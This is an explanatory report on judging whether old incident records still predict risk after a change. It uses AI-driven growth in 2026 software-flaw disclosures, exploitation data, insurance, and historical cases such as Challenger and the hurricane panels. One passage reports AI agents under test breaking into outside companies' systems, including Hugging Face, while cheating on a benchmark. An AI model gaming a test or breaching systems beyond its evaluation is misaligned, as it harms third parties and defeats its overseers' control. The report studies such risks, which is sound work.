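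Clauset then simulated histories in which the risk of large wars never changed, by keeping the real start dates and drawing each war's size at random from the record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years as peaceful as the one after 1940. Clauset also extended the simulations and the post-war pattern into the future to see how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence of a change. The pattern became statistically distinguishable from chance only after about another 100 years, and Clauset put the figure at 100 to 140 years in an interview with the magazine Nautilus. Even with no large war anywhere after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

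The two cases differ so much because the drop in coal disasters supplied some forty times as much information a year. By the information formula, it supplied about 1.09 units a year, while a fall from one large war every 6.2 years to one every 12.8 supplies about 0.027. War sizes also vary enormously, so long calm stretches are common even when nothing has changed. Clauset concluded that any change after the Second World War can't have been dramatic, but noted that with so few large wars any test has low power.

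Other researchers have learned more from the same wars by using the size of every war instead of counting only the large ones. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full distribution of battle deaths and found evidence of a change, most likely in 1950. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, applied a method designed for data with extreme values to two data sets that also include civil wars. They found changes in the 19th century, around the World Wars and near the end of the Cold War.

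These results don't directly contradict Clauset's, because a count of rare events can fail to show a change that is visible in their sizes. But methods that extract more information require more choices, such as how to define a war and whether to divide deaths by world population. Clauset argues that dividing by population nearly always produces an apparent decline, because population has grown so much. Dividing AI incidents by the number of users also produces an apparent decline whenever users grow faster than incidents, and it is right only if opportunities for harm grow in proportion to users.

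### Getting an answer sooner

Since the delay depends on information per year, the way to shorten it is to count something more frequent than serious incidents.

The easiest way to detect a change sooner is to pool related kinds of harm. Suppose an estimator tracks ten kinds of incident, each with a rate of 0.2 a year, for a total of 2 a year. If a jump quadruples all ten rates, the annual test on the total detects it 81% of the time, compared with 19% for a test on one kind. But if only one rate quadruples, the total rises to just 2.6 a year and the pooled test detects the change 5% of the time, so testing that kind alone would have been better. Testing all ten kinds separately, however, gives a 16% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

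Pooling therefore works when the same mechanism drives all the harms. Clauset considered adding civil wars, which are about three times as common as wars between states, but decided against it because they have different causes and tend to be smaller. In AI, break-ins that use the same model to write exploits can probably be pooled, but probably not with harmful chatbot conversations, even if one release affects both.

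Counting near misses provides far more data. If one near miss in ten becomes a serious incident, a rate of 2 serious incidents a year corresponds to 20 near misses. A test on the near misses then detects a doubling of the rate in 97% of years, compared with 21% for a test on serious incidents alone.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that could have led to reactor core damage if more had gone wrong. Analysts score each event by its conditional core damage probability, the chance that it would have ended in core damage, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, so an event with a 1% chance counts for much more than one with a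 chance of one in a million. The NRC uses the scores to follow trends in risk, and for a time set a limit of one event a year with a score of 1 in 1,000 or higher.

The scores are the weak point. The first report covered 1969 to 1979 and, according to the NRC's summary, put the rate of severe core damage between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Three events, including Three Mile Island, accounted for much of that estimate. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations reviewed the work in 1982 and concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high.

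The NRC (1983) set out the reasons for the gap, which are familiar from the worked case. The industry's analysts counted extra years of operation up to 1982 but left out the precursors from those years, which lowers the rate. They also gave credit for repairs made after Three Mile Island, which amounts to discounting old data after a change. Finally, they argued that the conditional probabilities were wrong because the original analysis did not represent the plants' actual equipment well.

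After a capability jump, the main problem is that near misses may become more likely to turn into serious incidents without becoming more frequent. If attackers still produce 20 near misses a year but a new model lets four in ten succeed instead of one in ten, serious incidents quadruple. The estimator has to use expert judgment to rescore the near misses for the new systems. The demonstrations and reported vulnerabilities in AI catalogues could also serve as precursors, but the estimator would first have to score each one the same way.

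Changes in risk show up soonest in events early in the chain from capability to harm. In the earlier example, criminals sent 1,000 tailored phishing attacks a year, which caused two break-ins. If the attacks are independent, a 10% rise in their number could be detected within a year about nine times out of ten, while a 10% rise in break-ins could not be detected for decades. In practice attacks come in campaigns, which makes the counts much noisier, but there are still far more attacks than break-ins to count.

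Signals inside a single AI conversation come faster still. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that the signal it tracks supplies about 3.5 units of information per token (a word or part of a word) once a model starts making things up. If one false alarm every 100 tokens is allowed, the theoretical minimum delay in detecting this is 1.3 tokens, although real detectors are slower.

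These early signals show a change in behaviour long before anyone can count the harm. Whether the harm follows depends on the later links. In the phishing example, the firms screened their mail, and four times as many attacks caused no extra break-ins. An alarm on an early link is a good reason to put more weight on the experts' prior, but only if the experts have said how well they expect the defences to hold. The incident count also needs checking before anyone uses it to confirm the alarm, because a change in reporting can look just like a change point.

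## What did the record show after the 2026 jump in cyber capability?

By December 2026, eight months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, there were enough new data on hacking to compare with the spring's forecasts and warnings. The data cover four stages: researchers find and publish software flaws, attackers use some of them, victims lose money, and insurers pay part of the loss. The number of published flaws grew a great deal, partly for reasons that had little to do with AI, while the counts at the later stages grew much less.

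### Two baselines for one year

Security researchers record software flaws in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Several hundred organisations, mostly software makers and security firms, are authorised to assign CVE numbers. A disclosure is the publication of a catalogue entry.

In February, two months before the jump, FIRST (2026), an international association of security teams, forecast a median of 59,427 vulnerability disclosures for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Under this forecast, a total below half the median is about as likely as one above twice the median. FIRST designed the model to capture the range of possible totals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST called a total of 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible" (Computer Weekly, 2026).

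In June FIRST raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs, with disclosures reported to be running 46% above forecast. The new forecast is only 11% above the February median of 59,427, and the 46% comes from a different baseline. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, compared disclosures from January to April with a month-by-month path that adds up to 43,757 for the year. That total is 26% below the median and 9% below the 48,150 disclosures of 2025, so the path predicted a fall. Gamblin does not reconcile the path with the median. They probably come from different models, one that extends the pattern of 2024 and 2025 and one built to cover a wide range. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, puts the 46% next to the median, which makes the miss look far bigger than it was.

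How surprising the first four months were depends almost entirely on the baseline. Gamblin counted 20,293 disclosures in those months. SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026) gives the figure for the same months of 2025. The last row shows FIRST's median spread over the year in the same proportions as the monthly path.

| Baseline for January to April | Disclosures | Excess in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
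| Monthly path | 13,873 | 46% |
| Same months of 2025 | 15,989 | 27% |
| FIRST's median | about 18,840 | 8% |

### Where the early excess came from

Disclosures exceeded the monthly path by 6,420. About 2,100 of that excess arose only because the path started below the 2025 level. The other 4,300 is growth over 2025, and two organisations account for an increase of that size.

Disclosures from GitHub, the software-hosting platform, rose from 785 to 4,313. GitHub had enlarged the team that reviews reports and was giving CVE numbers to old advisories that previously had only GitHub's own numbers. The security company VulnCheck went from 26 disclosures to 837 by assigning numbers to flaws that nobody else had claimed. Among the other issuers, gains and losses roughly cancelled. Disclosures from Linux, Chrome and Mozilla rose by about 520 combined, while those from two large issuers, Patchstack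 and MITRE, fell by about 1,900. Gamblin estimated that AI had found less than 1% of the disclosed flaws.

Some evidence counts against this reading. *The First CVE Wave* (AppSec Adventures, 2026) reports that GitHub told VulnCheck its increase was spread over many reporters and projects. That rules out a single person running a scanner but not a cataloguing drive, because the old advisories also came from many projects. The timing is better evidence, since disclosures were already 55% above the previous year's level in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. A change-point method applied to these counts would have detected a change, but too early and for the wrong reason.

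Gamblin also argued that the extra disclosures hardly mattered to defenders. He expected only 0.6% to 0.7% of the flaws that GitHub and VulnCheck were likely to publish in the rest of the year to need urgent attention. He counted a flaw as urgent if it was on the US government's list of exploited flaws or had at least a 10% chance of exploitation under EPSS, a standard scoring system. But EPSS is trained on past attacks. If a new model makes it easy to attack flaws that attackers used to ignore, EPSS will keep giving those flaws low scores until the attacks have happened.

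### After April

Gamblin expected the growth to level off once GitHub had worked through its backlog. His revised forecast, fitted to data up to the end of April, assumed that the current pattern of publication would continue, but that pattern lasted only a few weeks.

| Month | Revised forecast | Published | Change on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,937 | +74% |
| June | 5,498 | 7,952 | +116% |
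| July | 5,761 | 9,761 | +159% |
| August | 5,499 | 10,536 | +190% |

In September, the number of CVEs disclosed in 2026 passed the revised forecast of 66,000 (DefectDojo, 2026, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*). VulnCheck had counted 100,222 disclosures by 13 November, and another tracker had 97,664 the next morning (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). If disclosures continue at their average pace since the start of September, the year will end near 124,000, just above the top of FIRST's February forecast interval.

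The wide forecast made before the jump held up better than the revision made after it. FIRST's February interval was wide enough that a year of 100,000 was unusual but plausible. The revision used four more months of data, but it assumed the latest pattern would continue and gave a single figure for each month. An estimator who updates on the first few months after a jump can become overconfident in the same way.

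Backlogs can't explain the summer's rise in disclosures. Oracle's went from 376 in one quarter to 1,997 in the next, by SOCRadar's count, and IBM's from 172 to 486. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google's threat researchers as finding that high-risk disclosures rose 167%, from 131 in January to 350 in August. All disclosures rose by about 145% over the same months.

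Epoch AI (2026) tried to remove the cataloguing problem by counting only high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Linux. Before April, the highest monthly count was about 490. The count was around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July, about five times the pre-April high. Even these counts change, because people revise severity ratings after publication. An earlier version of the data put the pre-April high at about 440.

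Epoch AI warns that part of the rise in disclosures may come from more people looking for flaws. If researchers ran four times as many searches and each search found 25% more flaws, disclosures would rise fivefold, but only the 25% would reflect better tools. The two increases aren't independent, though, since many people search more because the models have made searching easier.

It is also hard to tell which flaws AI found. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 442 disclosures credited to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The true share could be almost anywhere between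 0.5% and a majority, because Bressers was giving a specialist's judgment and the 442 includes only formal credits.

Many flaws that AI finds never reach the catalogue. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. It had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, which had led to 733 published advisories. Gamblin reports that Mozilla fixed 271 old bugs found by an Anthropic model in a single version of Firefox, but published only 176 CVE entries in the first four months of the year, so many of the bugs apparently never got their own CVE number.

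The flood of reports has also changed how projects handle them, which will distort later comparisons. Since 26 October, curl has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws as public GitHub issues and kept its private channel for serious ones. More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity, so the number of private reports will drop sharply for reasons unrelated to curl's safety.

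Even a perfect disclosure count would be ambiguous evidence about harm. When a company publishes a flaw together with a fix, the fix protects machines that install it, but the description helps attackers target machines that don't. More disclosures could therefore mean more break-ins or fewer, depending on how fast people patch.

### Flaws that attackers used

VulnCheck also keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while disclosures grew by 45%. The ratio of exploited flaws to disclosures therefore fell from about 1.8% to 1.4%. It had been 2.7% in late 2023.

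The falling ratio is a poor measure of risk, though people have taken it as reassurance. Its numerator includes old flaws that attackers first used this year, while its denominator includes only new entries. The ratio falls when GitHub gives numbers to thousands of old advisories, even though doing so makes nobody safer.

The number of exploited flaws is a better guide than the ratio. It was about 450 in one half-year and 495 in the next, for which the Poisson model gives a 95% range for the true change from a 3% fall to a 25% rise. Only 12 of the 26 weeks came after 7 April, so if the whole increase fell in those weeks, the rate rose by about 22%. The data for the first half of 2026 are consistent with no change but rule out a quick doubling.

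Garrity warns that evidence of an attack often appears months or years after a flaw is disclosed. The median delay was 120 days in 2025. If that still held, evidence had appeared by the end of June 2026 for fewer than half of the flaws published in the first half of the year that attackers will eventually use. The earlier correction for late reports depends on this share, which may be changing, because the median delay fell to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

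Attackers may have become faster, but part of that fall comes from the growth in disclosures. When disclosures grow quickly, more of the available flaws are recent, so the typical exploited flaw is younger even if attackers treat each one as before. A fairer comparison gives every flaw the same time to be attacked. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 entered VulnCheck's catalogue within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. So attackers quickly exploited about as many new flaws as before, although they had many more to choose from.

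Garrity then looked at flaws credited to AI. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall 1.4%, and he concludes that such flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. But with only 14 cases, the 95% range for the AI share is 0.7% to 2.2%. The two percentages also measure different things, because the 1.4% is the ratio with old flaws in its numerator, while the 1.3% follows one group of flaws over time.

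A more serious limit is that all 1,061 were found by people who reported them. In April, people feared that attackers would use AI to find flaws and tell nobody. Such flaws are never credited to AI and turn up, if at all, as zero-days, which attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. VulnCheck's November count of two exploited flaws among Anthropic's 442 has the same limit. It is good evidence that careful disclosure works, but weak evidence about attackers with similar tools.

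Counts that run into the second half of the year show a clearer rise. Google's researchers counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, Woollacott reports. That is 1.7 times as many (95% range about 1.3 to 2.2). Zero-days rose less, from 8 a month to 11, or 1.4 times as many (range 1.0 to 1.8). The 2026 averages may understate the rise after the jump because they include January to March, which came before it. If exploitation stayed at 10.5 a month through March, it averaged about 22 a month from April to August.

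CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a shorter list, which federal agencies use to decide what to patch first. CISA added 324 flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than the 224 for 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). The list is far from complete, since VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of its 495 flaws against its decoy machines in the first half of the year, and CISA had listed only 12 of those. In their June update, FIRST's forecasters still described the dangerous subset as largely flat, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), but the autumn figures have made that judgment out of date.

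VulnCheck's figure for the second half is the hardest to interpret. Cornelißen gives 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November and says the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited has held at about 1.4%. If this continues the earlier count of 495, attackers exploited about 870 more flaws in four and a half months, and the monthly rate more than doubled. Exploitation would then have caught up with the growth in disclosures, after lagging behind it in the spring. But nobody has publicly reconciled the two figures, and VulnCheck may have counted differently or added older cases. The CISA list grew by 30 flaws in August, against an average of about 19 a month over three years, which is less than a doubling.

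| Link in the chain | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disclosures at 21 organisations (Epoch AI) | 490, record month | 2,500, July | 5.1 |
| All disclosures (SOCRadar) | 3,629, August 2025 | 10,536, August 2026 | 2.9 |
| Exploited flaws a month (Google) | 10.5, 2025 | 18, January–August | 1.7 |
| Additions to CISA's list (KBY Technologies) | 224, 2025 | 324, to 27 November | 1.4 |
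| Zero-days a month (Google) | 8, 2025 | 11, January–August | 1.4 |

Suppose the serious incidents in the worked case are break-ins through software flaws. An estimator could multiply the old rate of 2 a year by the growth in a measured step that leads to break-ins, preferably the one closest to them. The rise in exploited flaws gives 2.9 to 3.4 incidents a year, and the rise in all disclosures gives 5.8. The first range deserves more trust because exploitation is closer to the harm, and it is well below the experts' 8. It still assumes that each exploited flaw leads to as many break-ins as before, so 3.4 is too low if attackers now reach more victims with each flaw.

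Exploited flaws are also frequent enough to monitor. A monitor that gives one false alarm every 60 years should detect a rise from 10.5 a month to 18 within about two months, by the formula for detection delay. The real delay is longer because attacks come in campaigns, but still much shorter than the 10 months it takes to detect a quadrupling of serious incidents from 2 a year.

### What insurers expected to pay

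Insurers measure harm by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. In April 2026, a few days after Anthropic's announcement, CyberCube, which sells risk models to cyber insurers, published *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026). The paper estimates a 25% chance that a year's loss ratio ends 10 points above plan, a 10% chance that it ends 20 points above, and a low single-digit percentage chance that it ends 30 points above.

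These three probabilities fit a normal curve centred on the plan with a standard deviation of about 15 points. On that curve, a 30-point rise happens about once in 40 years. The US industry had a rise of that size in 2019, when rented ransomware spread rapidly among criminals and a serious Windows flaw called BlueKeep became public.

Suppose an insurer plans to pay out half its premiums. If its claims rise by 45%, as the additions to CISA's list did, its loss ratio goes up by about 22 points, which has a 7% chance under the curve. If claims double, the loss ratio goes up by 50 points, which has a chance of less than one in a thousand. Anyone who thinks the jump might have doubled the harm rate therefore can't use these figures unchanged. CyberCube presents them as its existing settings and calls Mythos a good reason to review them. Its catastrophe model also has a "High" setting for periods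 when attacks become easier, which works much like the "jump" hypothesis in the mixture of "no change" and "jump".

It will take longer to determine the jump's effect from insurance claims than from exploitation data. CyberCube's staff saw claims rise throughout 2019, but insurers as a group did not confront the rise until the annual accounts came out in early 2020. On that timetable, the first full accounts covering the Mythos jump will appear in early 2027. A yearly policy sold in March 2026 also keeps its old price until March 2027.

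The loss ratio can also rise because premiums fall. Cyber insurance was cheap and getting cheaper in 2026. If premiums fall by 10% while claims stay level, a loss ratio of 50% becomes 56%, which could be mistaken for an early sign of increasing danger. An estimator who wants a harm rate would do better to ask insurers for the number of claims per policy.

### AI incident databases and old incidents

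AI incident databases are the weakest of these sources for judging how a jump in AI capability affects hacking. They rely on news coverage and lack exposure figures. They also include a break-in only if someone learns that the attacker used AI, and a working exploit looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

An incident rate can be badly wrong when it is computed from data that were not collected to measure one. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gathered incidents from AIAAC, a public catalogue of AI incidents and controversies, and AI products from Product Hunt, a product-launch website. Its first batch covers 18 months up to October 2024 and has 346 incidents and 9,688 products. The second covers the next 20 months and has 1,688 incidents and 755 products. Incidents per month rose more than fourfold, but incidents per product rose about 63-fold, which is absurd as a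 measure of danger. The data were meant for matching incidents with products, but someone who downloaded the two lists could easily compute that rate.

Their own question is more useful after a jump, namely when an old incident is good evidence about a new product. Their system, RiskLens, describes every product and every incident by eight features and gives each pair a relevance score between 0 and 1:

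score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × text similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't. The β values are weights the system learned, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The type of technology got the largest weight, 1.18, followed by the field of application at 1.06, the scale of operation at 0.94 and the setting where people use the product at 0.86. The way users interact with the product got the smallest of the eight weights, 0.49. Similar wording in the two descriptions helped, but ranking by wording alone gave more than three times the squared error of the full model.

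For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens picked an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The two products are in different businesses but could fail in the same way. A search based on similar wording had instead suggested a dispute about the images used to train an art generator.

RiskLens beat the search by wording in 86% of 246 comparisons. It scored 85% on products from the following 20 months, even though the share of autonomous agents among the products had grown from 1% to 18%. This is encouraging for using old incident data through a period of fast change. However, GPT-4o judged the comparisons and had also supplied the ratings that RiskLens learned from. People checked a sample of 50 judgments and agreed with 86% of them. The tests didn't measure whether an incident like the recommended one later happened to the product.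 The score therefore shows how relevant an incident looks, and can't be used directly to decide how much to discount old data.

RiskLens's eight features also leave out how capable the system is, which matters after a capability jump. Two coding agents, one from before April 2026 and one from after, could match on all eight, and RiskLens would then treat an incident with the first as highly relevant to the second. That incident would show what could go wrong with the second agent, but not how often.

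An estimator can still use the idea by sorting old incidents by how they happened. Suppose that in the worked case 4 of the 10 old incidents began with a deceptive phone call to an employee, which the new model does not make easier, and 6 began with a software flaw, and that the 2 new incidents included one of each kind. The record for phone calls still applies in full and gives (4 + 1) ÷ (5 + 0.5), or 0.9 incidents a year. For software flaws, the estimator uses the experts' prior but lowers its mean from 8 to 7.2 because their total included phone calls. With the shape still at 2, this gives (2 + 1) ÷ (0.28 + 0.5), or about 3.9 a year. The total is 4.8 incidents a year instead of 5.3. The estimate changes little, but 4 of the old incidents now count in full for a reason that someone can check.

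Sorting fails when the old record has no incident of the right kind. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Epoch AI, they combined at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. No catalogue had counted cases of AI agents attacking an outside company on their own initiative, because until shortly before then no system could have done it. Anthropic then reported that its own models had compromised outside providers' systems several times during evaluations, though without finding or exploiting any complex flaws. The category went from empty to several entries within weeks, probably in part because the first case led others to check.

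The rate of such events is still mostly guesswork. If the opportunity began in April, the break-in at Hugging Face was one event in about four months, which under the Poisson model is consistent with anything from less than 0.1 to about 17 a year. Time is also a poor measure of exposure, because the chance of an escape depends on how many test runs the companies carry out, with which models and behind what barriers, and only the companies have that information.

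## What happened in earlier cases when the past stopped being a guide?

Rating agencies, NASA and insurers have each had to decide whether an old record still applied, and enough time has passed to compare their decisions with what happened. Economists have studied this problem most closely because their forecasts sometimes all go wrong together.

### Shifts in level

A forecast failure is a run of forecasts much worse than the model's past errors would suggest. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) trace such failures mainly to location shifts, which are changes in the level around which a series moves. An example is a harm rate that rises from 2 a year to 8 and stays there.

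A badly specified model rarely causes a forecast failure by itself. If a model of road accidents leaves out the weather, its forecasts are worse than they could be, but their errors stay about the same size from year to year, so the forecaster has already allowed for them. After a location shift, which is a sudden change in the average level of a series, the forecasts keep missing in the same direction. Many economic models prolong the misses because they are built on the assumption that a series returns to its old level. If unemployment jumps and stays high, such a model goes on forecasting a fall.

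Forecasters have two quick fixes that don't require knowing why the level of a series changed. An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Differencing models the changes in a series instead of its level, so the old level drops out. Clements and Hendry (1996) showed that models in differences can forecast better than models that return to an old equilibrium, and that intercept corrections can improve the equilibrium models' forecasts. The corrections may increase forecast variance.

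Suppose a series equals a fixed level plus noise with variance σ², and the level shifts by δ. A forecaster who keeps the old level has an expected squared error of δ² + σ². With an intercept correction, the forecast is the latest value, which also contains noise, so the expected squared error is 2σ². The correction therefore lowers the expected error only if the shift is larger than the noise's standard deviation, σ.

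In the worked case, an intercept correction raises the estimate from 2 incidents a year to 4. On average, the corrected estimate is closer to the truth only if the true rate has risen above about 5 a year; if it has risen to 4, the original estimate is still closer. Neither remedy helps until the shift shows up in the data, and in many fields the first evidence of a shift is a disaster.

### Mortgage securities before 2008

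Rating agencies gave their top rating, AAA, to thousands of securities built from American home loans. A bank pooled the loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. Losses reached the lowest layer first, so the top layer lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted together. The agencies estimated this risk largely from past defaults. The record was reassuring, because the country had not had a large, sustained fall in house prices since the 1930s and a borrower in trouble could usually sell the house and repay the loan.

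A long record of ordinary years gives good evidence about single defaults but almost none about mass defaults. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top layer loses money if more than 20 default. If borrowers default independently, the chance of such a loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that house prices fall across the country, which would raise each borrower's chance of default to 25%. The average default rate rises only from 5% to 5.4%, but the chance of a loss in the top layer rises to about 1 in 60.

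Even 70 years without a national fall in prices didn't justify ignoring the possibility of one. By the rule of three, that record puts an upper limit of about 4% on the yearly chance of a fall, which would mean roughly a one-in-five chance over five years.

The loans had changed as well. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had no model built for the combined risks of subprime loans (loans to people with weak credit) until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

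House prices fell by about a quarter between 2006 and 2012. The worst forecasts concerned collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pooled layers of other securities. Standard & Poor's had put the chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12%. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that, by the agency's internal figures, about 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the forecast.

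Ordinary mortgage securities lost less than their reputation suggests. The commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006, but a downgrade is not a default. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA-rated securities had lost 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. The CDOs failed much more often because they consisted mostly of lower layers of mortgage securities that would all fail in the same circumstances. Their ratings depended most on an assumption about joint defaults, for which past data provided the least evidence. Someone estimating the risk from hundreds of products that run on one AI model similarly lacks evidence about how often they would fail together.

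### The Space Shuttle's boosters

NASA's managers made the opposite mistake by disregarding a record that still applied. In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, on the programme's 25th flight, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, compared the risk estimates people had been using.

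NASA's range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Some of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle had two boosters, which doubles the chance of a failure per flight to about 1 in 25 for ordinary mature rockets and 1 in 50 with special care.

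NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that, at that rate, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Officials discounted the record of older rockets because those had flown without crews. For a vehicle with a crew, they wrote in 1985, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

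| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of a loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 (mature rockets) | 38% | 64% |
| 1 in 50 (with special care) | 62% | 40% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% | 0.025% |

The Shuttle's 24 safe flights were weak support for the managers, because by the rule of three they ruled out only a chance of loss above about 1 in 8 per flight.

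Even a slight doubt about the managers' argument should have changed their estimate. Suppose someone was 99% sure that the older rockets were irrelevant, but allowed a 1% chance that their loss rate of 1 in 25 still applied. The overall chance of a loss is then about 1 in 2,500, some forty times the managers' figure. When an argument for dropping a record makes the risk look tiny, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The mixture of "no change" and "jump" in the worked case accounts for this possibility automatically, as long as neither hypothesis starts with a probability of zero.

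NASA also had near misses and treated them as successes. Engineers knew that hot gas was eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. Nobody understood why it varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

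Feynman did discount old data when he had good reason. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in some 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 of those failures came in the first half, before engineers had found and fixed many of the faults. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. At 500 seconds a mission, that gave a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, and he added the risk from known faults that nobody had fixed yet. Counting all 16 failures equally would have given about 1 in 31.

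The Shuttle flew 135 times with two boosters each time, and one booster failed, on Challenger. NASA also lost Columbia in 2003, but the boosters did not cause that accident. One failure in 270 boosters is compatible with Feynman's estimate of 1 in 100 for carefully built rockets. If the rate were 1 in 50, there would be only about a 3% chance of one failure or none. NASA redesigned the joints after Challenger, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. The managers were right that the Shuttle's boosters differed from older rockets, but they overestimated the difference by a factor of hundreds.

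### Hurricanes after Katrina

Insurers estimate losses from rare disasters with catastrophe models, programs that simulate thousands of possible events. Until 2005, the hurricane models assumed that storms would strike the United States at their average rate since about 1900. The 2004 and 2005 seasons were both very destructive, and the second included Katrina. The Atlantic had also been busier for a decade, with an average of 8.5 hurricanes a year from 1995 to 2005 against 6.2 since 1950. Robert Muir-Wood of RMS, a leading modelling company, concluded that it was "no longer good enough to use the average", according to Institutional Investor's *RMS estimates 40% increase in modelled hurricane losses*.

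In October 2005, about six weeks after Katrina, RMS brought four hurricane scientists together in Bermuda to estimate hurricane rates for the next five years. Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007), in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*, describe the method. For the whole Atlantic, the panel gave 90% of the weight to the years since 1995 and 10% to the average since 1950. For the US coast, each scientist gave probabilities that the landfall rate would exceed various levels, and RMS averaged the results. The resulting estimate was 2.1 hurricane landfalls a year, 0.9 of them by major hurricanes (with winds of at least 111 miles an hour), compared with averages of 1.7 and 0.7 since 1900.

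These figures also imply credibility weights for landfalls. An average of 2.4 hurricanes a year had struck the coast since 1995, so the panel's estimate of 2.1 implies a weight of about 57% on the recent years. For major hurricanes, the panel's 0.9 equals the recent average, which leaves no weight on the long record. Landfall counts alone could not justify that, because about 10 major hurricanes had struck in 11 years when the long-run rate predicted about 7, and at that rate chance produces 10 or more about a fifth of the time. Even if the whole gap between the two averages was real, the formula for weighting data from before a break would have kept more than half the weight on the long record and given just under 0.8 major hurricanes a year.

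The panel had better evidence of a change at sea than of a change at landfall. RMS checked the landfall figure by multiplying the expected 3.9 major Atlantic hurricanes a year by 27%, the average share that strike the United States at that strength, which gives about one a year. But the share was only about 10% from 1995 to 2003, and it rose sharply in 2004 and 2005. The political scientist Roger Pielke (2009), in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*, found that the extra storms had appeared in the far east of the Atlantic, far from the US coast. The number of named storms explained only about 21% of the variation in landfalls. If Pielke is right, the panel was wrong to assume that an increase in storms at sea would carry through in full to landfalls, and inferring break-ins from the number of published software flaws is the same kind of error.

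The panel's independence is also doubtful. *$82 Billion Prediction* (Pielke, 2010) quotes a Sarasota Herald-Tribune investigation, which reported that all four scientists were among those who believed hurricane activity was rising. One of them, Jim Elsner, wanted to discuss where the storms would go, since his research pointed north towards the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. "We were just winging it," Elsner told the newspaper. Another, Kerry Emanuel, later said he would have been more sceptical had he known more, while a third, Tom Knutson, stood by his assessment. Muir-Wood told Institutional Investor that the five-year view would have been "less credible if we said it on our own".

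RMS held a second, larger panel a year later, and its main results came within 1% to 2% of the first panel's. That agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because three of the seven members had sat on the first panel and RMS showed its own statistical models to the group.

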